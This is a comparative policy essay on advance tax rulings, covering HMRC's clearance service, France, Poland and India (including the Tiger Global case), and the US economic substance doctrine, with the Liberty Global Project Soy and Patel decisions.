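HMRC aims to take 90 days on average from the written application, not including the time taken by the first two steps. The 90 days is not a deadline. HMRC and the company agree a target for each project, and it can slip if the company is slow to produce documents or the facts change.

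The clearance binds HMRC to its reading of the law as applied to the facts the company has fully disclosed. If HMRC confirms that the battery factory's cooling system counts as machinery and qualifies for a tax relief, it cannot change its mind in the third year just because a new official reads the rules differently. But the clearance does not protect the company if Parliament abolishes the relief, or if a court decides in somebody else's case that cooling systems are part of the building. It lasts for up to five years, and the law firm DWF notes that HMRC can renew it for another five. If someone buys the company, the clearance normally survives, but if someone buys only the factory, the new owner has to apply again.

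The company can disagree with the clearance and file its tax return on another basis, in which case HMRC is no longer bound on that point.

The company cannot appeal, however. Many businesses had asked for a different official or an independent panel to review refusals. The government declined, both for applications that HMRC rejects at the outset and for those where it reaches an answer that the company dislikes. It reasoned that the early meeting gives companies a chance to fix a weak application, and that they can still challenge HMRC in the usual way after filing a return. A later challenge is not much help to a company that is deciding whether to build a factory, because it would have to build the factory before it could bring one.

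The design deals with several of the general objections to clearances. The threshold limits the demand on staff. HMRC considers only projects where spending is imminent or the company has approved it internally, and the government has ruled out using the service to test alternative tax planning structures. It has also decided not to publish clearances for now, because they might reveal commercial secrets. This keeps them from promoters, but also from honest companies with the same question. Bloomberg Tax's *UK Allows Tax Certainty for Big Projects Already Underway* (2026) reported that HMRC can share a clearance with foreign tax authorities under international agreements.

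By early December 2026 HMRC did not appear to have released figures on how many companies had applied, how long it took to answer them or how often it agreed with them. The government has promised a review after the first year, which will also reconsider fees and publication.

### No clearance on purpose

The exclusions matter most for anyone worried about an anti-avoidance rule. HMRC will not give a clearance on the GAAR, on the targeted anti-avoidance rules that Parliament attaches to particular reliefs, or on any test of main purpose or motive. It also will not clear a transaction that it regards as tax avoidance. Martin could not get a clearance even if his house had cost £300 million, because the list also excludes the tax consequences of setting up a private trust.

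The exclusion is likely to matter most for the battery company's borrowing. British companies can normally deduct interest from their taxable profits, but the "unallowable purpose" rules deny the deduction to the extent that tax avoidance is a main purpose of the loan. Suppose the company borrows £600 million from another company in its group at 6 per cent. The interest is £36 million a year, and deducting it saves £9 million in corporation tax at 25 per cent. HMRC might confirm that the interest is deductible under the ordinary rules, but it will not confirm that the company borrowed for an acceptable reason, so the £9 million saving remains in some doubt.

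The government justified this exclusion by pointing to how much HMRC would have to investigate to form a final view of purpose. This argument has some merit. HMRC can decide whether a cooling system counts as machinery from the law and a description of the equipment. But to find out why a company borrowed from its own group, it might have to read board papers and emails, ask what other sources of finance the directors considered, and decide whether to believe the answers.

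This is a rather weak reason for refusing these particular applicants, though. The service handles a small number of enormous projects, and a few weeks of a specialist's time costs little compared with £9 million a year. HMRC also rules on taxpayers' purposes elsewhere, since the statutory clearances for share exchanges cover a main-purpose test, as Mishcon de Reya point out. Share exchanges may be easier to judge because they tend to follow familiar patterns, but these clearances show that HMRC can commit itself to a view of a taxpayer's purpose when Parliament has set up a procedure for it.

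A better reason, which the government hinted at in its original consultation, is that a clearance might be wrong. The applicant holds nearly all the evidence about its own motives and chooses what to put in the application. HMRC can withdraw a clearance that rests on incomplete facts, as the Matrix-Securities case showed, but it would first have to discover what the applicant left out.

The exclusion of the GAAR probably matters less to these companies than the exclusion of purpose tests. In the consultation, just over half of respondents wanted certainty about capital allowances, the reliefs for spending on equipment, and a similar share asked about VAT. A few mentioned the unallowable purpose rules. The government's summary records no request for clearances under the GAAR. This fits Aaronson's view that a narrow rule would not trouble ordinary business, although companies that build power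 stations are not typical taxpayers. HMRC's refusal to clear anything it regards as avoidance may also have reassured the companies somewhat, since a company that gets a clearance can infer that HMRC saw no avoidance in what it disclosed.

Aaronson hoped that once people trusted the GAAR, the government could start to reduce and simplify the detailed anti-avoidance rules, which would give taxpayers certainty. But Parliament is still adding to those rules. The *Finance Act 2026* has three new anti-avoidance sections on company and fund reorganisations alone. Mishcon de Reya explain that the government wanted HMRC to be able to apply the main-purpose test to selected parts of a transaction, after tribunals had insisted on looking at the whole. The same Act does replace a purpose test with an outcome test in one small area, certain donations to charity, so nobody has to establish why the donor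 gave.

### Low-risk views

A company that cannot get a clearance on the purpose of its loans can ask HMRC for a weaker assurance called a low-risk view. HMRC states in a letter that it sees a low risk of intervening later under the unallowable purpose rules for loans and derivatives. The letter does not cover the GAAR or any other purpose test. Australia's published risk zones work on a similar principle, but a low-risk view is private and concerns one company's arrangements.

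The battery company would raise the matter at its early meeting. Within ten working days HMRC would send a list of the documents it wanted, and the company would submit them with its clearance application. HMRC considers the request once it has accepted the main application into the service, even if it disagrees with the company about the tax treatment. Companies outside the service can ask only in "rare and compelling circumstances". The board that approves clearances has no part in the decision, which HMRC treats as an ordinary assessment of risk.

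The letter typically covers up to five years, like a clearance, but it commits HMRC to very little. HMRC has published the wording it expects to use, which is mostly reservations. The view is "administrative and non-binding". HMRC may still open an enquiry, demand more tax or fight the company in court. It may withdraw the view at any time, even if the facts and the law are unchanged and only its own policy or assessment of the risk is different. The company must have disclosed everything accurately and must report any new facts that might matter.

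The letter still has some value. HMRC has limited staff and is less likely to assign them to the same loan two years later if it has already read the documents and found little to worry about. A finance director could reasonably show the letter to the board. But it gives the company almost nothing to rely on if HMRC changes its mind. In that respect it is weaker than Part D of the GAAR guidance, which Martin can read for free and which a court must at least take into account.

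Asking for a view also has a drawback, because the company has to give HMRC its evidence about why it borrowed the money, perhaps years before anyone would have asked for it. If HMRC then declines to call the risk low, the company has disclosed its evidence without gaining any assurance.

The low-risk view also makes the government's reason for excluding purpose tests harder to accept. HMRC collects documents about purpose, holds meetings about them and forms an opinion. It may not do everything a final view would need, but it does much of the investigation that the government said would be too much. The company also goes through much of the trouble of applying for a clearance, but can get only a letter that HMRC is free to withdraw.

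## France, Poland and India: advance rulings on avoidance itself

Taxpayers in France, Poland and India can ask an official body to consider whether a plan is abusive before they carry it out. HMRC refuses to answer that question. Canada and Sweden also give rulings on their general anti-avoidance rules.

### France: six months to object

French law lets the tax authority (DGFiP) disregard an "abuse of law", meaning a legal arrangement that is fictitious, or that has no purpose except to save tax and goes against what the legislature intended. Under article L. 64 B of the tax procedures code, a taxpayer can ask in advance whether the authority would use this power. According to DGFiP's guidance, *Le rescrit abus de droit*, the request must concern documents that the authority could challenge as an abuse, and it must reach the central office in writing before anyone signs them. It must also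 contain everything the authority needs to judge what the transaction really is, including copies of all draft deeds, contracts and articles of association.

If the request meets these conditions and the authority does not reply within six months, it can no longer use the abuse procedure against that transaction.

Suppose Martin's country had the same system. He would send the authority the draft trust deed with a letter about his son's failing business. If he heard nothing for six months, he could set up the trust without worrying that the authority would later call it an abuse. But six months may be too long to wait if his son's creditors are about to take the house he lives in now.

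The rule makes the authority bear the consequences of its own delays. If HMRC misses its 90-day target for a large project, the company waits, whereas in France the taxpayer gets what he wanted if the official does nothing. This also saves work, because officials can leave harmless requests unanswered and concentrate on the doubtful ones. The risk is that a scheme gets through because nobody had time to read it. That risk may be why France's general ruling procedure does not treat silence as confirmation, a limit DGFiP points out in its guidance on mergers.

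The authority's silence also protects a taxpayer less than a letter of approval does. It blocks only the abuse procedure, so the authority can still demand more tax on other grounds. If the request failed any of the conditions, silence gives no protection. A taxpayer who forgot to enclose a draft shareholders' agreement, for example, might not find this out until an audit years later.

A French law of December 2018 added a second abuse procedure, in article L. 64 A, for arrangements whose purpose is mainly to save tax. BOFiP's *Procédure de l'abus de droit fiscal* (2020), part of the tax authority's official commentary, lists the advance ruling among the taxpayer's guarantees under this procedure too. The newer test is harder to apply because it requires weighing one purpose against another. Martin could answer the older test by saying that he wanted to house his son, but under the newer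 one somebody has to decide whether he wanted that more than he wanted to save £100,000.

The authority also rules on the purpose of company mergers and divisions. It will confirm that tax evasion is not one of a merger's main objectives, which is close to the kind of test Britain's new service excludes. The six-month limit applies here too, but if officials ask for more information, it restarts when they receive it.

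### Poland: protective opinions

Poland's GAAR, which took effect on 15 July 2016, allows the Head of the National Revenue Administration to tax people as if they had never created an artificial structure. *Postępowanie podatkowe w przypadku unikania opodatkowania* (2023), an article on the procedure, explains that, to make the rule less arbitrary, the legislature set up an advisory council and let taxpayers apply for a "protective opinion". For a fee, the Head reviews a transaction the taxpayer describes and, if satisfied, confirms that the GAAR will not apply to it.

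Krajowa Administracja Skarbowa publishes figures in *Stan spraw prowadzonych przez Szefa Krajowej Administracji Skarbowej w przedmiocie klauzuli ogólnej* (2026). The last column shows how many proceedings its Head opened with a view to applying the GAAR.

| Period | Opinions sought | Granted | Refused | Not examined, for formal reasons | New GAAR proceedings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2020 | 63 | 29 | 10 | 16 | 54 |
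| 2021 | 46 | 22 | 2 | 4 | 66 |
| 2022 | 34 | 26 | 10 | 6 | 43 |
| 2023 | 29 | 14 | 7 | 5 | 26 |
| 2024 | 37 | 18 | 10 | 4 | 47 |
| 2025 | 57 | 37 | 11 | 4 | 65 |
| January–June 2026 | 22 | 16 | 6 | 8 | 47 |
| Official total | 288 | 163 | 56 | 47 | 348 |

(The figures for opinions granted add up to 162, one short of the official total.)

When the Head decided an application on its merits, the applicant succeeded about three times in four. People with weak cases have little reason to pay a fee to show them to the office that would pursue them, so this rate isn't evidence that three quarters of Polish tax planning is acceptable.

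The country has averaged about 29 applications a year, which seems low. The GAAR may be narrow enough for most businesses to ignore, as Aaronson hoped the British rule would be. But the procedure could equally be too expensive or slow, or people may be afraid of drawing attention to themselves. Some may have dropped their plans rather than ask. Low take-up by itself therefore doesn't show whether taxpayers feel safe.

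From 2021 to 2025, yearly applications mostly rose and fell with new GAAR proceedings. Both were lowest in 2023 and highest in 2021 and 2025. Businesses may apply when they hear that the Head is using the rule. If so, applications may have been few in the early years partly because the Head rarely used it then, with only 18 decisions by the end of 2020. But five years of data can't establish much, and in the first half of 2026 proceedings clearly outnumbered applications.

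Demand for advance rulings may grow if GAAR proceedings become more common. Grant Thornton (2026), reviewing the rule's first decade, notes that the legislature expected at most about 46 GAAR cases a year on average. The actual average has been about 35, but the Head opened 65 cases in 2025 and 47 in the first six months of 2026.

The figures are also relevant to Aaronson's worry about the burden of clearances. Poland received 57 applications in its busiest year, which a small team of specialists could presumably handle, though Britain might get more.

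### India: a ruling body that must turn people away

India's GAAR applies to an "impermissible avoidance arrangement". The Income-tax Act of 1961, reproduced in Taxsutra's *Impermissible avoidance arrangement*, defines this as an arrangement whose main purpose is to obtain a tax benefit and which also lacks commercial substance, misuses the Act, creates rights that strangers would not normally agree to, or uses methods that people do not ordinarily use for honest purposes. If the main purpose of even one step is a tax benefit, the law presumes the same of the whole arrangement unless the taxpayer proves otherwise.

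The Act let people ask the Authority for Advance Rulings, a specialist body replaced by a new board in 2021, whether a proposed arrangement was impermissible. But Indian Kanoon's *Section 245R(2)(iii) in The Income Tax Act, 1961* required the Authority to reject any application about a transaction "designed prima facie for the avoidance of income-tax". "Prima facie" means on a first examination.

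The Act kept these two provisions from contradicting each other by exempting some applicants from the bar, apparently including those who asked the GAAR question itself. So someone could get an answer on whether an arrangement was avoidance, but could be turned away for asking whether they owed tax on it if it looked like avoidance.

The bar is much older than the GAAR. In one order, the Authority for Advance Rulings (1995) rejected several applications because it thought the only purpose of investing in the way described could be to avoid tax. But in *Canora Resources Ltd, In re*, it accepted that a taxpayer may use a legal method to plan his tax liability.

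### The Tiger Global case

Between 2011 and 2015, three Mauritian companies belonging to the American investment group Tiger Global bought shares in Flipkart, an online retailer. Flipkart's parent company was in Singapore, but most of its value came from India. In 2018 the three companies sold shares for about $2.083 billion, as part of Walmart's purchase of the business. They believed India's tax treaty with Mauritius exempted their gains.

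Before completing the sale, the companies asked Indian tax officials to confirm that the buyer did not have to withhold any tax. The officials refused in August 2018 because they suspected that people in the United States really controlled the companies' decisions and money. The companies then asked the Authority for Advance Rulings whether India could tax the gains.

In *Tiger Global International II Holdings, In re* (2020), India's Authority for Advance Rulings rejected the applications. It found that the companies' "head and brain" was outside Mauritius and that they were conduits for obtaining treaty benefits, so it declined to rule on whether the treaty applied.

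The companies had certificates of residence from the Mauritian tax authority. In August 2024 the Delhi High Court decided in their favour and called the certificates "sacrosanct", according to Supreme Court Observer's *Taxability of Share Sale under India–Mauritius DTAA* (2026). The court said officials could look behind a certificate only with compelling evidence of fraud, a sham or a complete lack of economic substance. It also objected to how the Authority had used its power to refuse. The Authority was supposed to take a first look, but its findings were "not tentative but conclusive", according to Nishith Desai Associates (2026).

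The Supreme Court reversed this on 15 January 2026. It held that the Authority needed only to be satisfied, from an initial examination of the documents, that the transaction was designed to avoid tax. The law firm AZB & Partners (2026) read the judgment as leaving the burden on the Authority but setting a much lower standard than proof. The Court also held that a residency certificate makes a company eligible to claim treaty benefits but does not conclusively prove that it is resident.

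This left the companies with Circular No. 789, which India's Central Board of Direct Taxes had published in 2000. It told the Board's officers to accept a Mauritian certificate as sufficient evidence of residence. According to EY's *Supreme Court of India rules on tax treaty eligibility* (2026), the Court held that later legislation had superseded the circular. KPMG (2026) adds that the Court set aside the circulars and earlier judgments because they predated the GAAR.

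The Court was right that a circular cannot override a statute. Britain's example of the grandfather with seven trusts illustrates a similar point about old assurances, but a grandfather who copies it today can check the current law first. Tiger Global bought its shares while the circular was in use, and when the law changed it was too late to structure the purchase differently. An assurance is of little use to a long-term investor if the authority can withdraw it between the purchase and the sale.

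The judgment is harder to defend where it goes beyond the refusal to rule. The Court excused the Authority's brief examination because the Authority was only deciding whether to hear the case. Yet the Court itself went on to hold that the GAAR applied and that India could tax the gains, so the companies were refused a ruling but still received a decision against them. In one passage quoted in LiveLaw's *Transaction Designed For Tax Avoidance* (2026), the Court found that the tax department had "proved" impermissible avoidance, and also that the evidence showed this "prima facie", which is a different standard. King Stubb & Kasiva's *The Tiger Global Judgment* puts some of the blame on the companies, whose lawyers allowed an argument about whether the Authority should hear the case to become an argument about who was right.

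The government has since restored some certainty. The Court had held that buying an investment before April 2017 was not enough to keep the gains outside the GAAR, which left it unclear whether the GAAR applied to them. Malik (2026) reports in *CBDT Eases GAAR Concerns for Investments Made Before April 2017* that the Board amended its rules at the start of April 2026 to exclude such gains. This works like a safe harbour and is simple to use, because an investor has to prove a date instead of a purpose. But the Court's findings on certificates and economic substance still stand, according to an article on Mondaq.

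On 4 December 2026 the Board went further and allowed its officers to accept the foreign residence of investors who bought before April 2017 if those investors submit a form, a certificate and evidence of the purchase date, according to IANS's *CBDT eases tax treaty claim process for pre-2017 foreign investors* (2026). Investors who bought later must give details of their owners, directors, board meetings, bank accounts and staff.

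### Evidence of purpose before the event

The British government argued that HMRC would have to investigate too much before it could clear a taxpayer's purpose. France and Poland reduce this problem by putting much of the burden on the applicant, who has to hand over the draft documents in France and pay a fee in Poland.

Drafts are good evidence of what people are committing themselves to do, but weaker evidence of why. If Ruth sent the French authority a draft deed giving her house to a trust, and did not mention that the trustees would return it after ten months, the papers would look much like Martin's. The ruling would not fully protect her, because she would have left out something the authority needed to know. But to deprive her of the ruling, the authority would have to show that she had planned the return from the beginning. It would then be investigating her purpose after the event,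 as it would have without a ruling.

The applications to the Indian Authority in the Tiger Global case date from 2019, after the sale, when the companies had existed for years. The Authority could therefore look at who had actually controlled the money. This is better evidence of purpose than a set of drafts, but it comes too late to help anyone decide what to do.

### Refusal as a signal

Suppose 100 companies ask for a ruling on avoidance, and 20 of them have abusive plans. The authority refuses 16 of those 20 and 8 of the 80 honest companies. Two thirds of the refused companies have abusive plans, compared with a fifth of all applicants. A bank that learns of a refusal has good reason to be wary, even though a third of the refused companies have done nothing wrong.

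If the authority refused all 100, the bank would learn nothing. HMRC refuses to rule on the GAAR for anyone, which doesn't help Martin but doesn't make him look guilty either. It also refuses to clear transactions that it regards as avoidance, and because that refusal is selective, it could make him look guilty.

In Poland, the Head who refuses a protective opinion also opens GAAR proceedings, decides them and hears the appeals. A company that goes ahead after a refusal has therefore already disclosed its plans to the official likely to challenge them. However, the Head counts formal rejections separately, so an applicant with an incomplete file need not be mistaken for one whose plan failed on its merits.

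A different official issues Poland's ordinary advance rulings, and can refuse to give one on the presumption that the GAAR might apply. Naskręt, in *Ograniczenie prawa do korzystania z indywidualnych interpretacji podatkowych*, argues that these refusals have become an attractive tool for the authorities, and that the authorities misread the provision and weaken taxpayers' trust. *Znaczenie wykładni prawa podatkowego wobec sankcyjnego charakteru przepisów dotyczących klauzuli* (2023) found that such refusals were becoming more frequent. A company that only wanted to know how to treat an expense may learn that an official suspects it of avoidance. It can then apply for a protective opinion to address that suspicion, but it has to pay for this second procedure.

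The Indian case shows how much asking for a ruling can harm the applicant. The Authority's order named the companies and described them as conduits, and nearly six years later the Supreme Court relied on the same suspicion to let India tax them. In *Tiger Global Before the Supreme Court*, Bhattacharya (2026) writes that the judgment changed the balance between certainty for treaty users and action against avoidance. Advisers would now have to warn clients that asking about tax could lead to a damaging finding about their purpose, on a standard well below proof. Clients with something to hide would probably not have asked anyway, so the warning will mostly deter people with an honest but complicated case.

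The December 2026 rules modestly protect later investors, but not applicants for rulings, against suspicion at first glance. Officers must write down their reasons and get a senior official's approval before investigating a later investor's claim to treaty benefits further.

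## The American refusal to publish a list of safe transactions

The main American purpose-based override is the economic substance doctrine. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) won't rule in advance on whether the doctrine applies. HMRC won't give advance rulings on the GAAR either, but it publishes examples of arrangements it accepts. The IRS has refused to publish a list of safe transactions, even though Congress backed the doctrine with a penalty that good faith does not excuse.

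### The economic substance doctrine

Judges created the economic substance doctrine. Evelyn Gregory wanted some shares that her company owned, and she would have paid more tax if the company had given them to her as a dividend. So she had it put them into a new company, which passed them to her and closed within days. In 1935 the Supreme Court accepted that she had followed the terms of the law on corporate reorganisations, but ruled that she owed the tax anyway. Appeal courts later disagreed about the test, as Judge Jones of the Tax Court recounted in *Patel v. Commissioner* (2025). Some required a transaction to have both a real economic effect and a business purpose, some accepted either, and others weighed a range of factors.

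In 2010, Congress wrote the stricter version into section 7701(o) of the tax code. Where the doctrine is relevant, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from its federal income tax effects, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than saving that tax. Expected profit counts only if it is substantial compared with the tax saving. An expected profit of $50,000 would hardly help a company defend a deal that saves it $10 million in tax.

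Many ordinary decisions would fail this test. A subsidiary that borrows from its parent instead of issuing shares to it may do so only for the interest deduction, and the choice leaves the group no richer or poorer before tax. The American test has no equivalent of Britain's double reasonableness, so the company's main protection is that the test applies only where the doctrine is "relevant".

Congress did not define "relevant". It told courts to decide whether the doctrine is relevant "in the same manner as if this subsection had never been enacted". But as the law firm Miller & Chevalier pointed out in *Notice Provides Little Meaningful Guidance on the IRS's Plans*, courts had never treated relevance as a separate step. They had applied the doctrine in some cases and not in others, without explaining how they chose.

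### A penalty without excuses

A taxpayer who loses under the doctrine owes the tax plus a penalty of 20 per cent of the underpayment, or 40 per cent if the return did not adequately disclose the relevant facts. If the underpayment is $10 million, the penalty is $2 million or $4 million.

Taxpayers can escape other American 20 per cent penalties, such as the one for negligence, by showing reasonable cause and good faith. They can often do so if they gave a competent, independent adviser all the facts and honestly followed the advice. Congress removed that defence for the economic substance penalty. A company that follows the advice of excellent lawyers and discloses everything will still owe the 20 per cent if a court later disagrees with them.

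A lawyer's opinion is therefore worth less than it used to be, and a statement from the IRS would be worth more. The New York State Bar Association Tax Section's *Report on Codification of the Economic Substance Doctrine* (2011) agreed with officials that the new law should not greatly change the doctrine's scope, but called the penalty "truly a sea change". The report also expressed concern that IRS agents would misuse the doctrine in good faith by raising it routinely in audits.

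The penalty also gives companies a reason to disclose harmless planning. Suppose a company is 95 per cent sure of its $10 million saving and expects an audit either way. Its expected penalty is $200,000 if it doesn't disclose and $100,000 if it does. Miller & Chevalier predicted that companies would disclose "garden-variety" planning. If enough of them did, the IRS would have to look for the real schemes among a great many disclosure forms for harmless transactions.

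### Four ordinary choices

The Joint Committee on Taxation, whose staff explain tax bills for Congress, offered some reassurance. According to its explanation of the 2010 law, Congress did not mean to disturb certain basic business transactions merely because a taxpayer had chosen between real economic alternatives for tax reasons. It gave four examples:

- funding a business with debt or with shares;
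- using a foreign or a domestic company to make a foreign investment;
- carrying out a corporate organisation or reorganisation;
- using a related company in a transaction, provided the two deal on the terms that strangers would accept.

These examples are not in the statute, so advisers asked the IRS to adopt them formally and add to them, which would have created an "angel list". The IRS declined in *Notice 2010-62* (2010), saying that it and the Treasury did not intend to issue general guidance on which types of transactions the doctrine applies to. It also refused to give private letter rulings, the American form of advance ruling, on whether the doctrine is relevant to a transaction or whether a transaction passes the test. It promised to respect earlier authorities that had found the doctrine irrelevant to particular tax benefits, but did not mention the Joint Committee's four choices.

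A company can still ask for a ruling on the ordinary tax treatment of its deal. Miller & Chevalier thought a favourable ruling might imply that the deal did not violate the doctrine, but that the time and expense would deter many companies. *Substance, Form and Ambiguity* (Alvarez & Marsal, 2014) reports that advisers kept hoping for a list until December 2013, when the IRS confirmed that it would issue neither a list nor further guidance.

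### Whether a list would have worked

Officials objected that any list would cover either too much or too little. Mrs Gregory's case began the doctrine, and her transaction was, on paper, a corporate reorganisation, which is one of the four choices. A list that exempted reorganisations without qualification would have covered too much, because it would have exempted her transaction.

A list that covers too little can also cast doubt on legitimate transactions. If it includes loans from a parent company but not leases, an IRS agent may suspect that leases were left out deliberately, and the company's own lawyers may advise against a sound lease for the same reason. The IRS could keep adding entries, but each one would give promoters another transaction to use in tax shelters.

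These are good objections to a bare list of categories, but they are weaker against worked examples like HMRC's, which include facts and reasons. HMRC can clear R's interest-free loan to an old family trust and explain that a new trust might change the answer, whereas a list entry for "loans to family trusts" would clear loans to either.

The refusal also does harm, mostly to people with nothing to hide. They must either pay for advice that can't protect them from the penalty or give up some legitimate planning. The New York lawyers added that courts do not bring cases themselves and rarely raise the doctrine unprompted. The government decides when to use the doctrine, so the lawyers thought it should, in fairness, explain at least broadly what standards it would apply.

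As a compromise, they proposed that the IRS publish a few principles instead of a list. The doctrine would not be relevant to a choice that the tax code expressly offers, such as an election on how to classify a business, or where the tax benefit was "clearly consistent" with the purposes of the law. A court could still apply the doctrine to a series of transactions that used such an election in a way Congress had not intended. These principles would have done little to resolve hard cases, but they might have stopped an inexperienced agent from challenging a routine election.

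### Instructions to examiners

The IRS did restrain its own staff. In September 2010 it required examiners of large and mid-sized businesses to get approval from a senior executive, the Director of Field Operations, before proposing an economic substance penalty. Miller & Chevalier took this as a strong signal to reserve the penalty for the most egregious cases.

In July 2011 the IRS extended the approval requirement to any use of the doctrine and set out four stages. The examiner first looked for signs that the doctrine was inappropriate, such as a deal with no unnecessary steps, and then for signs that it might be appropriate, such as a deal that outside advisers had promoted. Third, the examiner worked through a set of questions. According to Mondaq's *Waiting for Guidance*, these included whether there was a better argument against the transaction, whether it involved tax credits that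 Congress had designed to encourage it, and whether courts had looked at similar transactions without mentioning the doctrine. The examiner could ask the executive for approval only after completing these stages and with the support of two levels of management.

The instructions also told examiners that the doctrine was probably inappropriate for the Joint Committee's four choices. The instructions were public, so companies got something quite close to an angel list. But the IRS had addressed them to its own employees, and a taxpayer could not rely on them in court.

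The IRS could also change the requirement for an executive's approval without asking anyone. In April 2022 it dropped the requirement and announced that it planned to consider the economic substance doctrine more often in audits, according to Holland & Hart's *Economic Substance Doctrine Nullifies Transaction*. In *Expedited Challenges to Economic Substance*, the tax lawyer Hale Sheppard writes that protections for taxpayers have eroded and finds that challenges under the doctrine are increasing.

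### Project Soy

Liberty Global, Inc. (LGI) is an American telecommunications company with a British parent. In 2018 it held a majority stake in Telenet, a Belgian telecoms group, and selling the stake to its parent would have produced a taxable gain of about $2.4 billion.

A 2017 tax reform offered a way to avoid the tax. Under the new rules, an American company that sells a foreign subsidiary may treat its gain as a dividend, up to its share of the subsidiary's accumulated earnings, and deduct the dividend. Congress allowed the deduction because a separate new tax, GILTI, would normally have applied to those earnings already. But GILTI applies only if the subsidiary has an American shareholder on the last day of its tax year. If LGI sold Telenet a few days before the end of December, it could claim the deduction and nobody would pay GILTI.

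Telenet did not have enough earnings to shield the whole gain from tax. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Notice of Amended Complaint* (2022) puts LGI's share of those earnings at about $98 million, which would have left about $2.3 billion of the gain taxable. LGI and its advisers at Deloitte therefore designed a plan to create more earnings, code-named Project Soy, which went through sixteen versions.

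1. Telenet's operating company cancelled about €4.3 billion of the capital that its Belgian holding company had put in, which left it owing the holding company that amount.
2. The holding company bought a small finance company from within the operating company's group for $4. The finance company had lent money to the operating company. American tax law had ignored these loans because it treated all three companies as one.
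3. The operating company changed its legal form, so American tax law began to treat it as a separate corporation. The loans sprang to life for tax purposes. On paper, the holding company had just exchanged its whole business for shares, debt and "profit certificates", which gave it $4.8 billion of earnings.
4. On 28 December 2018 LGI's group sold its stake to the British parent for a $3.2 billion note.

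The first three steps took place over Christmas, on 25 and 26 December, and as far as anyone has suggested, Telenet's customers noticed nothing.

In June 2019 the Treasury issued a regulation to close the gap retrospectively. LGI at first complied, then claimed the regulation was invalid and sued for a refund of about $110 million. A judge agreed that the Treasury had skipped the required public consultation. The government then turned to the economic substance doctrine and won in 2023.

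LGI had conceded that the first three steps did not change its economic position and had no substantial purpose apart from tax, so the only remaining question was whether the doctrine was relevant. LGI argued that it had complied with every provision, and that organising a corporation and choosing how to fund it were basic business transactions of the kind the Joint Committee had described.

In *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States* (2026), the Tenth Circuit rejected both arguments by two votes to one. Judge Murphy, writing for the majority, held that the doctrine is relevant when taxpayers use the code mechanically "to obtain a benefit not intended by Congress". He treated the whole of Project Soy as the transaction to be judged. LGI had carried out all four steps within four days, and it admitted that it would probably not have taken the first three without the fourth. Murphy reasoned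 that if a few basic steps could protect a larger plan, advisers would quickly learn to put some into every scheme.

The judges did not impose or discuss a penalty, since the case concerned a refund. In a separate suit filed in 2022, the government is claiming another $237 million in tax and a 20 per cent penalty of $47 million. At the 40 per cent rate, the penalty would be about $95 million. Holland & Hart reported that the two sides expected the refund case to settle the main dispute in the second suit, but that it was unclear how they would deal with the penalty.

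### The dissent

Judge Eid, dissenting, thought the economic substance doctrine was not relevant to Project Soy. In her view, the doctrine helps courts interpret words in a tax law that depend on economic reality or the taxpayer's motive. A court may ask whether a taxpayer who deducts a "loss" really lost anything, but she saw no economic reality to examine when a law simply lets a business choose its classification. She thought the majority had given the government "a blank check" to attack any transaction it dislikes. She would have sent the case back for the district court to consider the government's alternative argument under the step transaction doctrine, which lets courts treat linked steps as one transaction.

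Eid relied on the 1991 Supreme Court case *Cottage Savings*, in which a savings association made a sale to generate tax losses. The sale did not substantially affect its economic position, but the losses were real and the Court allowed them. LGI's gain was real too, and LGI had chosen only when to sell. Eid also found the government inconsistent. It called the $4.8 billion of earnings artificial because LGI had sold on 28 December, but it would have taxed the same earnings if LGI had sold on the 31st.

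That is her best point, but it can be answered. Nobody needs to object to paper earnings that produce both a tax and a deduction, because the deduction comes only with the tax. LGI arranged to get the deduction without the tax. Eid would reply that Congress created the gap and should close it, and Ruth might say much the same about her house.

This approach would make the law more predictable, because a company could tell from the provision it was using whether the doctrine might apply. But Ruth would probably do well under it, because her son really lived in the house, the trustees really owned it, and she chose only when to take it back.

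LGI asked the full Tenth Circuit to rehear *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States*. The court refused in an order dated 17 August 2026, with three of its twelve active judges voting to rehear the case. LGI then had ninety days to petition the Supreme Court, unless that Court extended the deadline.

### A surgeon's insurance companies

Eid argued that her reading matched the Tax Court's, which had decided *Patel* unanimously five months before the Tenth Circuit's ruling. Dr Patel, an eye surgeon in Texas, set up two small insurance companies to insure his own businesses. The businesses deducted the premiums, and the insurers paid no tax on them as long as each received less than an annual limit, initially $1.2 million. Over the four years in dispute, he paid his own insurers more than $4.5 million. He also kept his commercial policies, which covered many of the same risks for between $68,000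 and $106,000 a year. His assistant once emailed to ask for the maximum he could pay in.

The Tax Court had already disallowed the deductions in 2024 because the arrangement was not insurance, so the doctrine now mattered only for the penalty. Judge Jones held that whether the doctrine is relevant is a separate question from whether a transaction passes the two-part test, and that a court must answer it first. Otherwise, the word "relevant" in the statute would have no effect. To decide relevance, she compared the case with earlier ones and found a close match from 1995, in which a company had deducted premiums that ended up with its own thinly funded insurer in Bermuda. She therefore found the doctrine relevant, and the Patels failed both parts of the test.

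The Patels had not disclosed the arrangement adequately, so they owed a 40 per cent penalty for 2014 and 2015. On the court's figures they had underpaid by $484,420 for 2014, which makes that year's penalty about $194,000, instead of $97,000 with adequate disclosure. They escaped the economic substance penalty for 2013 because an IRS agent had not obtained a supervisor's approval. The Patels could enforce that requirement because Congress had written it into law, but they could not have enforced the requirement for executive approval that the IRS introduced and later dropped.

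*Patel* gives taxpayers clearer guidance than *Liberty Global* does. An adviser can look up whether courts have applied the doctrine to a similar deal, which is easier than working out what Congress would have thought. But the method works best for deals that courts have already condemned. In a later insurance case, *Kadau*, the taxpayers conceded that the doctrine was relevant, according to the legal blog Federal Tax Procedure (2026). For a new kind of transaction, lawyers can argue over which precedent is closest. For example, the government could have compared Project Soy to Mrs Gregory's reorganisation, while LGI could have compared it to the sale in *Cottage Savings*.

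The answer may also depend on where the taxpayer is based. The Tax Court follows the court that would hear an appeal in the case, so a company in Denver, which is in the Tenth Circuit, cannot rely on *Patel*. The law firm Davis Polk says in *Divided 10th Circuit Affirms District Court Economic Substance Doctrine* that the two decisions are in tension and that the appeal court gave little guidance.

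### Safe steps in an unsafe plan

The Tenth Circuit held only that the Joint Committee's four choices do not protect a larger plan. It did not decide whether they are safe on their own. An angel list could have included the same limit by exempting each listed transaction only when it stands alone. Suppose 1,000 companies borrow from their parents in a year, and five of the loans are parts of schemes. A list with that condition would reassure the other 995 companies without protecting the five. The danger of combined steps is therefore a rather poor reason not to write a list, since careful drafting can address it.

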